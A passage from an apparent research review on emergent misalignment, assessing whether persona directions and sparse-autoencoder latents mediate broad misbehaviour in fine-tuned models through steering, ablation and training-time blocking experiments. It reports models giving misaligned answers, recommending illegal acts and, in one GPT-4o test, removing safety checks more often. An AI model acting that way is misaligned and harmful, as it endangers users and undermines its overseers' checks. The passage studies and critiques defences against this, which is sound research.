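The 2.83% average over three runs also leaves out a fourth, which gave one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. Drake and Eberstadt had good reason to drop it, since one example is not enough to compute a reliable direction. But the average therefore describes only training runs that produced enough misaligned answers to compute one.

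A direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice had a weaker effect. Adding it to the base model produced a modest amount of misalignment, which clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. Fine-tuning had made about 22% of answers misaligned, so adding the direction reproduced only a small part of its effect.

### Whether fine-tuning moves the model that way, and how far

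All three experiments show that adding some directions to a model can produce misalignment. To conclude that fine-tuning works through one of them, we also need to know that fine-tuning moves the model far enough along that direction to affect its behaviour, and that adding a constant vector affects the model in roughly the same way as the learned change.

In GPT-4o, training on bad advice or insecure code clearly raised latent #10. Some of Vetter and colleagues' latents did not rise as clearly after fine-tuning. One in Gemma 3 responds to text that advocates killing, and steering with it made 12.5% of answers misaligned. Its increase in activation ranked 200th among latents after training on bad legal advice and 4,063rd after bad medical advice, and its activation fell after bad security advice. The model trained on bad security advice still gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, so its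 misalignment did not come from an increase in this latent.

Qwen's most effective latent, which represents the view that the ends justify the means, ranked 107th, 645th and 1,430th in the three domains. It may have contributed to the behaviour of some of the Qwen models but not others.

It is harder to tell whether steering shifts the model as far as fine-tuning does, because all three experiments choose the steering strength by looking at the behaviour. Wang and colleagues raise it until the answers start to break down. Vetter and colleagues use the strength that gives the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt choose one from the range where misalignment has risen but coherence has not yet collapsed. Any of these strengths may shift the model much further than fine-tuning does. This probably happened in Gemma 3, where steering produced 62% misalignment and fine-tuning never produced more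 than 35%. Fine-tuning may instead have raised the latent just as far while making other changes that held misalignment down, but this seems less likely.

Researchers could match the dose. Both models first read the same texts, and the researcher records the latent's mean activation in each. Because α is in the same units as the latent's activation, the matched strength is simply the difference between the two means:

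$$\alpha^{*} = \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(0)}$$

The superscripts stand for the fine-tuned model (1) and the original (0). For a persona vector v, which has no activation of its own, the researcher projects the change in the residual stream onto it:

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{(\bar h^{(1)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The experimenter then runs the original model with the persona direction added at strength α*, at fractions and multiples of α*, and with random directions of the same lengths. If adding the persona direction at α* brings the original model close to the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate, the direction can account for most of the effect. If misalignment appears only at five or ten times α*, the direction explains little of the effect without other changes.

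Most of the measurements needed for this test already exist. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on insecure code. At rank 1, the model moved 15.1 units along the persona direction, and 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. At rank 32, it moved 8.8 units, and 3.4% were misaligned in their main comparison. Adding 15.1 units and, separately, 8.8 units to the original instruction-tuned model would show how much of those rates the direction can produce by itself.

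Matching matters because the effect of steering is not proportional to its strength. In the transplants, misalignment rose as the strength entered a certain range, and coherence collapsed above that range. A shift below the range may have no visible effect, as may have happened with latent #10 in the GPT-4o model trained on 5% bad data.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) show that steering can work at strengths well beyond ordinary values. Their altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B is a difference of means, so a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between altruistic and non-altruistic answers. At a strength of 3, or three times that difference, the model's average gift in a game where it divides $100 rose from $15 to $55. The study involved no fine-tuning, but it shows how steering strength can be measured against a persona vector's own scale.

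### A constant push and a varying activation

Even steering that matches a latent's average activation in the fine-tuned model may imitate fine-tuning poorly, because most SAE latents are zero most of the time. A latent with an activation of 20 at one token in twenty and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with a constant activation of 1, but the two could affect an answer very differently. A large activation at the tokens that determine whether the answer recommends something illegal might matter more than a small activation throughout.

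Steering also adds the direction for every question, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to raise a latent for some questions and leave it low for others. Because steering acts on the tokens of the user's question too, it can change how the model processes the request before it writes anything.

This objection is weaker for the latents that Wang and colleagues found. Many of them track properties that persist through long stretches of a document, such as sarcasm, and don't depend on particular words. Such a latent would normally stay active over many tokens, so a constant push resembles its activity fairly well. The objection is stronger for a latent that responds to short expressions.

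Strong steering can also change how a model sounds more than how it acts. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. Raising the altruism vector's strength from 0 to 5 tripled the judge model's altruism ratings but increased the amount offered by only half. With a forgiveness vector, the judge rated answers as more forgiving, while the model's choices in several games became less forgiving. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang also saw answers whose reasoning did not match the final decision.

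For emergent misalignment, a similar risk is that steering makes the model sound like a villain and the judge scores how it sounds rather than what it does. The coherence limit would not catch this, since a model can sound like a villain and still be coherent. Tests of what the model does are more reassuring, such as the one in which GPT-4o removed more safety checks when steered with #10.

### Results that depend on the choice of questions and strength

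Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions to rank the latents, select the ten that steered best, and measure the effect of those ten. When researchers pick the highest scores from 1,000 candidates, some of those scores are partly due to luck or a quirk of the questions, and those latents will score lower on new questions. Choosing latents on 22 of the questions and testing them on the other 22 would have been a simple safeguard.

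Still, latent #10 is unlikely to be an artefact of the questions. Its effect on illegal recommendations appeared on the broader prompts, and the tests of safety checks used different tasks. Wang and colleagues also repeated the ranking without the 44 questions, using only activations on the fine-tuning data, and #10 and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 whose activation rose most. They did not repeat the steering stage this way, so the result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning raises these latents than that they affect behaviour.

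The problem is more serious for the weaker latents in Vetter and colleagues' study, because their evaluation has only eight questions. A latent that made every answer to one question misaligned, and changed nothing else, would score 12.5%. Of the 25 latents they counted as successes, 15 scored 12.5% or less. Some of these may have a broad but weak effect, while others may push the model towards a harmful answer only on one or two questions related to the latent's subject. Distinguishing these cases would require the rate for each question, not just the overall rate.

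Choosing the best strength also inflates the figures. With 240 answers and a true rate of 10%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 2 points. If five strengths all had that true rate, the highest measured rate would average a little over 12%. The real error is probably larger, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Vetter and colleagues also tried additional strengths for promising latents, which made high scores for those latents more likely.

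The main contrast with the random latents still holds. They were also measured at their best strength, and they averaged at most 0.2%. An inflation of two or three points also makes little difference to a rate of 62%, but it matters for latents near 5% and for ranking latents with similar rates.

### The argument from many models and datasets

Defenders of the persona account can reasonably reply that similar directions keep appearing. Latent #10 rose in every GPT-4o model that synthetic data had misaligned, and latents with similar meanings rose in four open models. Wang and colleagues could find the important latents by comparing the original model with just one misaligned model, and subtracting those latents reduced misalignment in several models. Arditi and Chen's search, which used a different selection method, had already found three of Vetter and colleagues' four successful Llama latents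 and one of their five in Qwen. It would be odd if so many datasets raised directions that produce misalignment and those directions played no part in the result.

Adding the persona direction to a model that was not fine-tuned produces misalignment. This rules out the direction being only a readout or a side effect of training, since steering with either would not have that effect. The result has also been repeated, so it is unlikely to come from a few lucky measurements.

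But repeating the steering experiment on more models would not show whether fine-tuning causes misalignment through the persona latent or whether the latent is merely able to produce it. Almost any harmful training data might slightly raise a latent for malicious characters, because the data resemble what such characters say. Steering strongly along that latent might also make any model talk like a villain, whether or not the small rise caused the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model towards the persona direction during training on insecure code produced no more broad misalignment than random pushes did, so a direction that produces misalignment when added to a finished model may not be one that training can use.

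The directions are also less uniform than the reply suggests. Drake and Eberstadt computed separate directions from Qwen models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, correcting for the fact that activations in these models vary much more in some directions than in others. The code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same code data scored 0.75 to 0.84. In this model family at least, different datasets seem to produce mostly different directions that share a component, which weakens the case for one persona behind all of them.

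The reply also lacks a comparison group. In both the GPT-4o and the open-model studies, researchers chose the latents they steered upward, and the random controls, from those that fine-tuning had raised. A model trained on millions of novels and news stories probably has many latents for villains, crimes and cruelty, and fine-tuning may leave most of them unchanged. Steering a sample of these unchanged latents, matched in meaning to the ones that produced misalignment, would show whether they produce it just as often. If they did, a latent's steering effect would reflect its meaning and be very weak evidence about why the fine-tuned model misbehaves.

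## Removing a persona direction from a fine-tuned model

Adding a persona direction to an ordinary model shows what the direction can do, but not what it does in a fine-tuned model. To test that, researchers remove the direction from the fine-tuned model and count the misaligned answers that remain. Most teams that have tried this found large reductions, sometimes to zero. But "ablation" covers several operations that remove the direction to different degrees, and some interventions with no obvious connection to malicious characters reduce misalignment just as well.

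### Four operations

Let h be the residual stream at one token in the fine-tuned model, d a persona direction, and d̂ the same direction scaled to length 1. Negative steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction at every token, whether or not the direction is present there:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, d$$

Projection measures how far the residual stream points along the direction at each token and subtracts exactly that much, which leaves a component of zero:

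$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Zeroing a latent subtracts only what the SAE attributes to that latent, whose activation is a(h):

$$h' = h - a(h)\, d$$

Zeroing the latent differs from projecting out d because other latents and the reconstruction error can also have components along d, which zeroing leaves in place.

Resetting a latent gives it the activation a⁽⁰⁾ that the original model has when it reads the same text:

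$$h' = h - \big(a(h) - a^{(0)}\big)\, d$$

For a persona vector, which has no activation, the researcher replaces the component of h along the vector with the original model's component.

Only resetting matches the definition of an indirect effect. Measuring the removal version of that effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), requires an operation that undoes only what fine-tuning did to the latent. Suppose the component along a persona direction averages 2 in the original model and 5 in the fine-tuned one. Resetting returns it to 2. Projection takes it to 0, which also removes the 2 units that the original, well-behaved model had. Negative steering that subtracts 10 units takes it to −5, which neither model may ever reach on its own.

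Negative steering can overcorrect. Latent activations are normally zero or positive, so a value of −5 doesn't correspond to any activation of the latent. It may still affect later layers, for instance by making the answers unusually cautious, and misalignment would then fall because steering had added caution. The misalignment rate can't go below 0%, so a model that steering has returned exactly to normal and one that it has pushed far past normal both score zero. A measure that can rise above or fall below its normal value, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests, would help to tell them apart.

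Resetting also takes the most compute of the four operations, because the original model has to process every token the fine-tuned model generates. The suppression experiments below all use negative steering, projection or strengthening other latents, though one comparison amounts to a reset.

### Subtracting persona latents

Wang and colleagues subtracted each of their ten latents from GPT-4o models that they had misaligned with insecure code or obviously bad advice. They again used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, and misalignment fell. They had picked the latents for their ability to produce misalignment, so testing whether subtracting them reduces it is a partly independent check. Subtraction also worked across models trained on different data. But the incoherence limit doesn't measure how much fine-tuning had added to each latent, so they may have subtracted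 much more than that amount.

Vetter and colleagues did the same in open models and found that how strongly a latent induces misalignment is only loosely related to how well subtracting it suppresses misalignment. The table gives misalignment rates for four of their latents. The first column of figures is the rate after adding the latent to an aligned model, and the other three are the rates after subtracting it from models trained on bad medical, legal or security advice.

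| Latent | Added to aligned model | Subtracted, medical | Subtracted, legal | Subtracted, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2, no steering* | | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 36% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Moralising about gender | 35% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| *Gemma 3, no steering* | | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
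| AI and space colonisation | 4% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

In Gemma 2, the megalomania and gender latents produced almost the same amount of misalignment, but subtracting the megalomania latent nearly eliminated misalignment, while subtracting the gender latent left 42% to 87% of it. In Gemma 3, a latent for science fiction about artificial intelligence produced the least misalignment of the nine latents that produced any, but subtracting it reduced misalignment more than subtracting the jailbreak persona latent did in two of the three fine-tuned models.

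Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a latent works best when the way it produces misalignment matches whatever is driving misalignment in the fine-tuned model. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with one of their Qwen latents, the one for the view that the ends justify the means. By rank, this latent rose most in the legal model and least in the security model. If subtraction worked by undoing that rise, it should have helped most in the legal model, but it removed only 16% of the misalignment there, compared with 84% in the medical model and 45% in the security model. Ranks only roughly indicate how much a latent rose, but subtraction's large effect in the medical model probably has little to do with reversing the change that training made to the latent.

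The strengths used also suggest that subtraction probably removes more than fine-tuning had added. In Gemma 3, Vetter and colleagues subtracted between 3,500 and 5,500 units, similar to the 5,200 added to get the jailbreak latent's 62%.

The table also somewhat overstates the latents' effect, because each figure is the lowest rate among the strengths that they tried, and a rate of 0.4% is a single misaligned answer. A more serious problem is that they tested random latents only for inducing misalignment. Without results from subtracting random latents at similar strengths, we can't tell how much of the suppression any large change to the activations would have caused.

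### Projecting out a direction

Projecting out a direction requires no choice of strength, which removes one source of doubt. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used this method on Qwen2.5-14B in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice using nine rank-1 LoRA adapters in nine of its 48 layers, after which 11.25% of its answers were misaligned. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers, which gave 48 directions.

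Projecting each layer's own direction out of that layer reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%. Projecting the layer-24 direction out of every layer reduced it to 1%, so removing a single direction eliminated about 91% of the misaligned answers.

The researchers took these directions from the same model they then repaired, which makes it easier for the repair to succeed. Each direction is defined as whatever separates that model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Part of it may only reflect words the model has already written, though removing it could still interrupt a harmful answer partway through.

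Taking a direction from one model and removing it from another is a better test, because the direction wasn't fitted to the behaviour it is meant to remove. Soligo and colleagues took the medical direction from the nine-adapter model and projected it out of a model trained on reckless extreme-sports advice using a much larger LoRA of 336 adapters. Misalignment fell by 78%, from 20.2% to 4.5%.

#### A comparison that amounts to a reset

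In the same work, Soligo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that gives more direct evidence about mediation. They trained a version of the model with just one rank-1 adapter, at layer 24. At each token, the adapter computes a number s and adds s times a fixed vector B to the residual stream. This addition is the only change that fine-tuning made to the model.

They then projected the misalignment direction out of the residual stream at layer 24, which cut misalignment by 76%. Projecting it out of B instead cut misalignment by only 30%.

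Projecting the direction out of B is a reset. If h⁽⁰⁾ is what the original model would have at layer 24 on the same text, the altered model has

$$h' = h^{(0)} + s\,\big(B - (B\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h'\cdot\hat d = h^{(0)}\cdot\hat d$$

The component along the direction is then the same as in the original model, while everything else the adapter learned stays in place. On this reading, fine-tuning's change along the direction accounts for about 30% of the misalignment. The larger figure from projection also includes the effect of removing a component that the original model already had.

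The comparison suggests that projection can more than double a direction's apparent share of the effect. Soligo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and present the comparison as evidence that B and the misalignment direction share something. It also covers only one model, with an unusually simple kind of fine-tuning. The possible inflation still matters because most of the evidence for mediation comes from projection or from negative steering, which can overshoot further.

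The 70% that survived the reset may still have involved the persona, because a reset at layer 24 measures only what passes through the misalignment direction at that layer. B and the misalignment direction are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04. But when Soligo and colleagues steered with each of them separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, far above what random vectors give. The rest of B may therefore reach some of the same later representations by another route.

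#### How cleanly the learned change divides

The nine-adapter model let them look for the carrier in the weights. Using simple classifiers on the adapters' outputs, they found that six adapters tracked general misalignment and two tracked medical misalignment. When they amplified the two medical adapters and reversed the six general ones, misalignment was 13%, and 30% of answers discussed medicine, compared with about 1% without steering. None of the questions were about medicine.

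The two medical adapters can also produce plenty of general misalignment. Amplifying them alone made 75% of answers misaligned, more than the 52% from amplifying the six general adapters, and only 7.7% of answers were specifically medical misalignment. So although reversing the six general adapters seems to separate the narrow lesson from the broad misbehaviour, it may have suppressed the misbehaviour simply by pushing against it.

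### What remains after half the effect is gone

Drake and Eberstadt ran their ablation on a Qwen2.5-32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They couldn't use their fully fine-tuned insecure-code model because it had almost no misalignment to remove. Projecting the medical model's own persona direction out of a band of layers lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, at matched coherence. Projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%.

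This is a fall from about 171 to 78 misaligned answers out of 800, or 54%. Strictly, the fall should be measured as a share of the misaligned answers that fine-tuning added. If the baseline is the model trained on good medical advice, which has a rate of 1.0%, the share rises slightly to 57%.

When Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of all layers, the rate fell by 86%, to 3.1%, but the answers became less coherent. Their rate is a share of all answers, so some of the further drop from 9.8% to 3.1% may have come from damage to the model. The figure at matched coherence is therefore safer to rely on.

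Later layers could account for the remaining 9.8% by writing the direction back into the residual stream after the ablated band. This would fit the larger effect of ablating all layers. The direction may also have changed other parts of the residual stream before that band, and the projection doesn't remove those changes.

The misalignment may instead be spread over many directions. Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence for this when they broke the weight change from medical fine-tuning into components and put only the largest ones back into the model. Misalignment rose steadily as they restored more components, up to 256, and levelled off near the full rate. The same procedure with the good-advice model produced almost no misalignment. If one direction carried the whole effect, a few components would probably have been enough, although many components could also contribute to a single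 direction.

A badly estimated direction is a less likely explanation. Drake and Eberstadt estimated their persona directions from separate halves of the answers, and the two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly. Using more answers would probably not have changed the direction enough to remove the rest of the behaviour.

They describe the result as evidence that the persona is causally necessary, while noting that ablation does not eliminate the misalignment. "Necessary" is too strong, because nearly half the misalignment remains. The 54% reduction is also not a reliable estimate of the indirect effect. The true share could be smaller, because projection also removes whatever the original model had along the direction, or larger, if a backup route compensates for the ablation. The experiment covers one training run.

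The random control may also be weak. In a model whose residual stream has 5,120 entries, a random direction contains on average about 0.02% of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out barely changes the activation and is unlikely to change the model's behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt describe their random control as matched in norm. This is a serious comparison if they matched the size of the change to the residual stream, but a weak one if they only gave the random direction the same length. A stronger control for projection is a meaningful direction along which the activations vary a lot. Drake and Eberstadt tested one such direction, the persona direction from insecure code, and their result conflicts with that of Soligo and colleagues.

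### Whether different datasets share a direction

Soligo and colleagues conclude from their transfer result that differently trained models share a common representation of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing the insecure-code direction from their medical model did not remove its misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 reduced this rate to 1.30%, but ablating a direction taken from the same base model trained on insecure code raised it from 4.48% to 15.28%.

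| | Soligo and colleagues | Drake and Eberstadt | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
| Direction from | Bad medical advice, small LoRA | Insecure code, LoRA | Insecure code, full fine-tuning |
| Removed from | Extreme-sports advice, large LoRA | Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning |
| Layers | All | A band | Layer 32 |
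| Result | 20.2% to 4.5% | Behaviour remains | 4.48% to 15.28% |

The three results conflict less than they seem. Soligo and colleagues moved a direction from one kind of bad advice to another, while the other two teams moved a direction from code to advice. The medical and sports datasets came from the same research group and have the same form, a user's question followed by a harmful recommendation, whereas the insecure-code dataset contains programs. A direction shared by models trained on bad advice, and mostly absent from models trained on code, would explain all three results except the increase in Olmo.

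The format of training data could matter more than its subject. Li and colleagues changed the format of datasets but kept their content, for instance by turning medical advice into functions that return the advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower, on average across all their comparisons, after training on the code versions. The directions they extracted from models trained on advice or ordinary chat were also much more alike than directions from models trained on code.

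Other differences between the studies could still be responsible. Soligo and colleagues projected their direction out of every layer, a stronger intervention than removing it from one layer or a band of layers. Drake and Eberstadt took their code direction from a LoRA model and removed it from a fully fine-tuned one, and this mismatch in training methods could have prevented the direction from transferring. The mismatch is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned both of their models and the code direction still failed to transfer.

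Wang and colleagues found that subtracting latents in GPT-4o suppressed misalignment whether the model had been trained on code or on advice. This also complicates a simple division between the two. Perhaps GPT-4o represents them more similarly than Qwen and Olmo do. It is also possible that strong negative steering suppresses misalignment from any source, in which case the result isn't evidence of a shared mediator.

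#### Why removing a direction could increase misalignment

Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model more than tripled its misalignment rate from 4.48%. If the direction had nothing to do with the model's misalignment, the rate should have stayed about the same. Li and colleagues reasonably treat this result as evidence against a direction common to all datasets, but their interpretation doesn't explain the increase.

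One possible explanation comes from the formula for projection, which removes a negative component as readily as a positive one. Suppose the medical model's activations normally point away from the insecure-code direction, with a component of −c. Projecting the direction out then gives

$$h' = h - (-c)\,\hat d = h + c\,\hat d$$

which is the same as steering towards misalignment with strength c. In that case, the code direction does affect the medical model, and the model was normally on its safe side. The ablation would have shown the direction working as a protection, with no shared cause of the misalignment.

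Comparing the average component along the direction in the original and medical models would show whether this happened. Li and colleagues report no random-direction ablation for this test, so another possibility is that many changes at layer 32 make this model worse. That seems less likely, because removing the model's own direction helped.

Separate directions would not rule out mediation, because training on code and training on medical advice could each work through its own direction. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to fine-tune one base model separately on each dataset, then ablate each dataset's direction in the versions trained on the other datasets, at the same layers and with proper controls. Existing studies have tested a few of these combinations, in three different models.

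### Turning misalignment off without touching the persona

Even if removing a direction stops the behaviour completely, the direction may not have carried it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin did not cause. Misalignment in these models is also easy to turn off. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% by training it further on only 120 examples of secure code.

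In OpenAI's follow-up study of helpful-assistant latents, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most, numbered from #-1. He added each latent to the misaligned GPT-4o models at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the median length of the residual stream. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream, this turns the stream by about 22 degrees, which is a large change.

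Intervening on latent #-1, the "assistant persona" latent, lowered misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1%. No other latent in the study realigned the models without making them less coherent. The intervention did not directly change any latent for a malicious character.

Among the other nine of the ten strongest realigning latents, several represent advice or the answers in question-and-answer pages, which fits the idea of a helpful assistant. But one represents grief-filled notices, another quotations in official announcements, and another legal and financial jargon. Steering towards these three probably realigns the model because a model pushed towards a solemn or official style rarely recommends robbing a bank, whatever made it inclined to do so. Fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice is unlikely to have misaligned the model by weakening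 its tendency to write in such styles.

Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open models. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding a latent for statements of the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%, or 4 answers out of 240. In Gemma 2, a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the rate from 27.50% to 1.25%. In Qwen, a latent for warnings about safety and consent lowered it to 2.50%. In most cases, the same latents also reduced misalignment in the models trained on legal or security advice.

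These reductions can't all be separate shares of what fine-tuning did. In the Llama medical model, subtracting a latent for propagandistic praise removed 87% of the misalignment and adding the assistant-role latent removed 93%, which would total 180%. The two latents could lie on the same causal path, so that interrupting it at either point stops the behaviour. Alternatively, one or both interventions could override the misalignment without reversing anything that caused it. Suppression rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

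In OpenAI's account, the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. The main evidence is that persona latents can move a model towards misalignment or away from it, but many of the best realigning latents did little when Dupré la Tour subtracted them from the original GPT-4o. The fall in these realigning latents during fine-tuning is therefore probably not enough to misalign a model on its own, though it could still matter in combination with a rise in the persona latents.

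This account may well be right. All the realigning latents in the study had fallen during fine-tuning, so adding them reverses part of what training did. But the steering test doesn't show how much of that reversal is needed, because it used the same strength, 0.4 times the residual stream's length, for all 1,000 latents, however far each one fell. The grief latent suggests that steering at this strength can suppress misalignment by changing style alone. Returning latent #-1 to its original activation in the misaligned models, and no further, would show how much of the misalignment depends on its fall. Doing the same with latent #10 would allow a direct comparison between the effects of losing the assistant persona and gaining the villain persona.

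## Blocking a persona direction during fine-tuning

Ablating a persona direction in a finished model tests whether that model uses the direction, but not whether fine-tuning could have produced broad misalignment without it. If researchers block the direction from the start of fine-tuning, training can still change the rest of the model to fit the bad examples, and broad misalignment may develop in another way.

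A fine-tuned model may depend on a direction even if training would have found a substitute had that direction been blocked. Ablating the direction would then repair the model, but blocking it during training would not have prevented the problem. Blocking could also work where ablation fails, if a direction helps early in training but other parts of the model take over its role by the end.

Researchers also have to check whether the model learned the narrow task it was trained on, which in most of these studies is itself harmful, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong advice on one subject. If a block prevents both the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour, it may have stopped the model from learning at all. If the model learns the narrow task but behaves well elsewhere, the blocked direction was probably part of how the misbehaviour would have spread.

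### Projecting the direction out

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. At every training step, the method projects chosen directions out of the residual stream, so the model has to fit the data without them. After training, the researchers switch the projection off and test the model.

The projection works by removing the training signal along the direction. Write P for the operation that removes the component along d̂. Later layers receive Ph instead of h, so the gradient of the loss L at that point is

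$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = P\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial (Ph)}$$

which has no component along d̂. If a weight change only makes earlier layers write more of the direction into the residual stream, it doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't favour it. Testing without the projection matters because a low misalignment rate with the projection still on could come from ablation alone.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The directions came from SAEs and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, so the result isn't specifically about a persona direction.

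Drake and Eberstadt ran the test with a single persona direction, training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. After ordinary training, 4.75% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 1.6% with the persona direction projected out during training and 4.4% with a random direction projected out. This suggests that the persona direction accounts for much of the misalignment, but they trained only one model per condition.

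The effect on the narrow skill, writing insecure code, is harder to judge. When the persona direction was projected out during training, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when a random direction was projected out. But the figure for the ordinary LoRA model was about 28%, and projecting out a random direction should barely affect training. Either the evaluations differed, or training with any projection weakened the narrow skill.

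Drake and Eberstadt explain the result by treating the persona as a shortcut. Before fine-tuning, moving the instruction-tuned model towards the persona direction lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction gave a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, which doesn't misalign this model, the slope was only −0.004. This fits their view that the model learns the narrow skill without the persona during full fine-tuning. However, the initial slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the early benefit wasn't specific to insecure code.

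### Penalising selected latents

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) changed the training loss instead of the activations. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and compared the result with the original model, using an SAE at layer 20 of 32. They selected 20 latents that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Unlike Wang and colleagues' ten, this set could include latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning.

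They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in K^+} \max\big(0,\, a_i - a_i^{(0)}\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \max\big(0,\, a_i^{(0)} - a_i\big)^2\Big]$$

K⁺ contains the latents that had risen and K⁻ those that had fallen. The reference value a⁽⁰⁾ comes from a frozen copy of the original model run on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A latent in K⁺ adds to the loss only when it rises above a⁽⁰⁾, so the penalty is the training-time counterpart of resetting a latent.

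Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. With λ at 1,000 the rate fell to 21%, and at 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 largely avoided this incoherence and still reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested on 29 questions that they had not used to choose the latents, so the result doesn't have the selection problem of the earlier steering studies.

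Blocking the same 20 latents also worked when the model was fine-tuned on other subjects. Across six domains, one intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the intended task fell by only 4% in relative terms. The models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on, but seldom misbehaved elsewhere. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn the narrow task without the broad behaviour.

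Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random latent rarely rises enough to be penalised. Penalising the 20 latents that had shifted most is a better control, and it reduced misalignment only partly, so the choice of latents matters.

Misalignment dropped sharply only when the penalty covered about 13 latents, and penalising just the last three of those had little effect, so the results don't suggest that a single villain latent is responsible. Penalising only the rising latents, or only the falling ones, was less effective than penalising both. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose latents by their effects rather than by what they seem to represent, so some may not represent characters.

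### Adding the vector in advance

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes preventative steering, which steers the model towards the unwanted trait during training by adding that trait's vector. If an evil persona would help the model fit the bad examples, the added vector already provides it, so changing the weights to produce it reduces the loss by less. After training, the researchers remove the vector, and the model should be less evil than ordinary fine-tuning would have made it.

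Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, with vector | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, with vector |
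|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Broad misalignment fell by 96.6% on average. The model learned to write insecure code just as well as before, but learned much less of the bad advice. One explanation is that the evil vector itself made the model give bad advice during training, so training didn't have to change the weights to produce it. If so, bad advice shares more of its mechanism with broad misalignment than insecure code does.

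Kaczér and colleagues also reduced misalignment by 94.3% without intervening on the persona directly. They mixed 5% harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does. The models still learned all four narrow tasks. This result could fit the persona account, since a malicious persona would raise the loss on the harmless examples, but it would also fit any other account in which those examples penalise broad misbehaviour.

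#### Costs and side effects

Preventative steering did little harm to ordinary supervised training on harmless tasks, but it stopped the model from improving under reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on school maths, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91% without steering. With the evil vector added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so the vector probably also made those answers worse to learn from.

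Chen and Arditi measured a milder drawback in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary training gave 93% accuracy on the new facts. Preventative steering strong enough to return hallucination to its original level reduced accuracy to 79%, whereas steering the model after training to reach the same hallucination level reduced it to 37%. Preventative steering didn't reduce general knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU.

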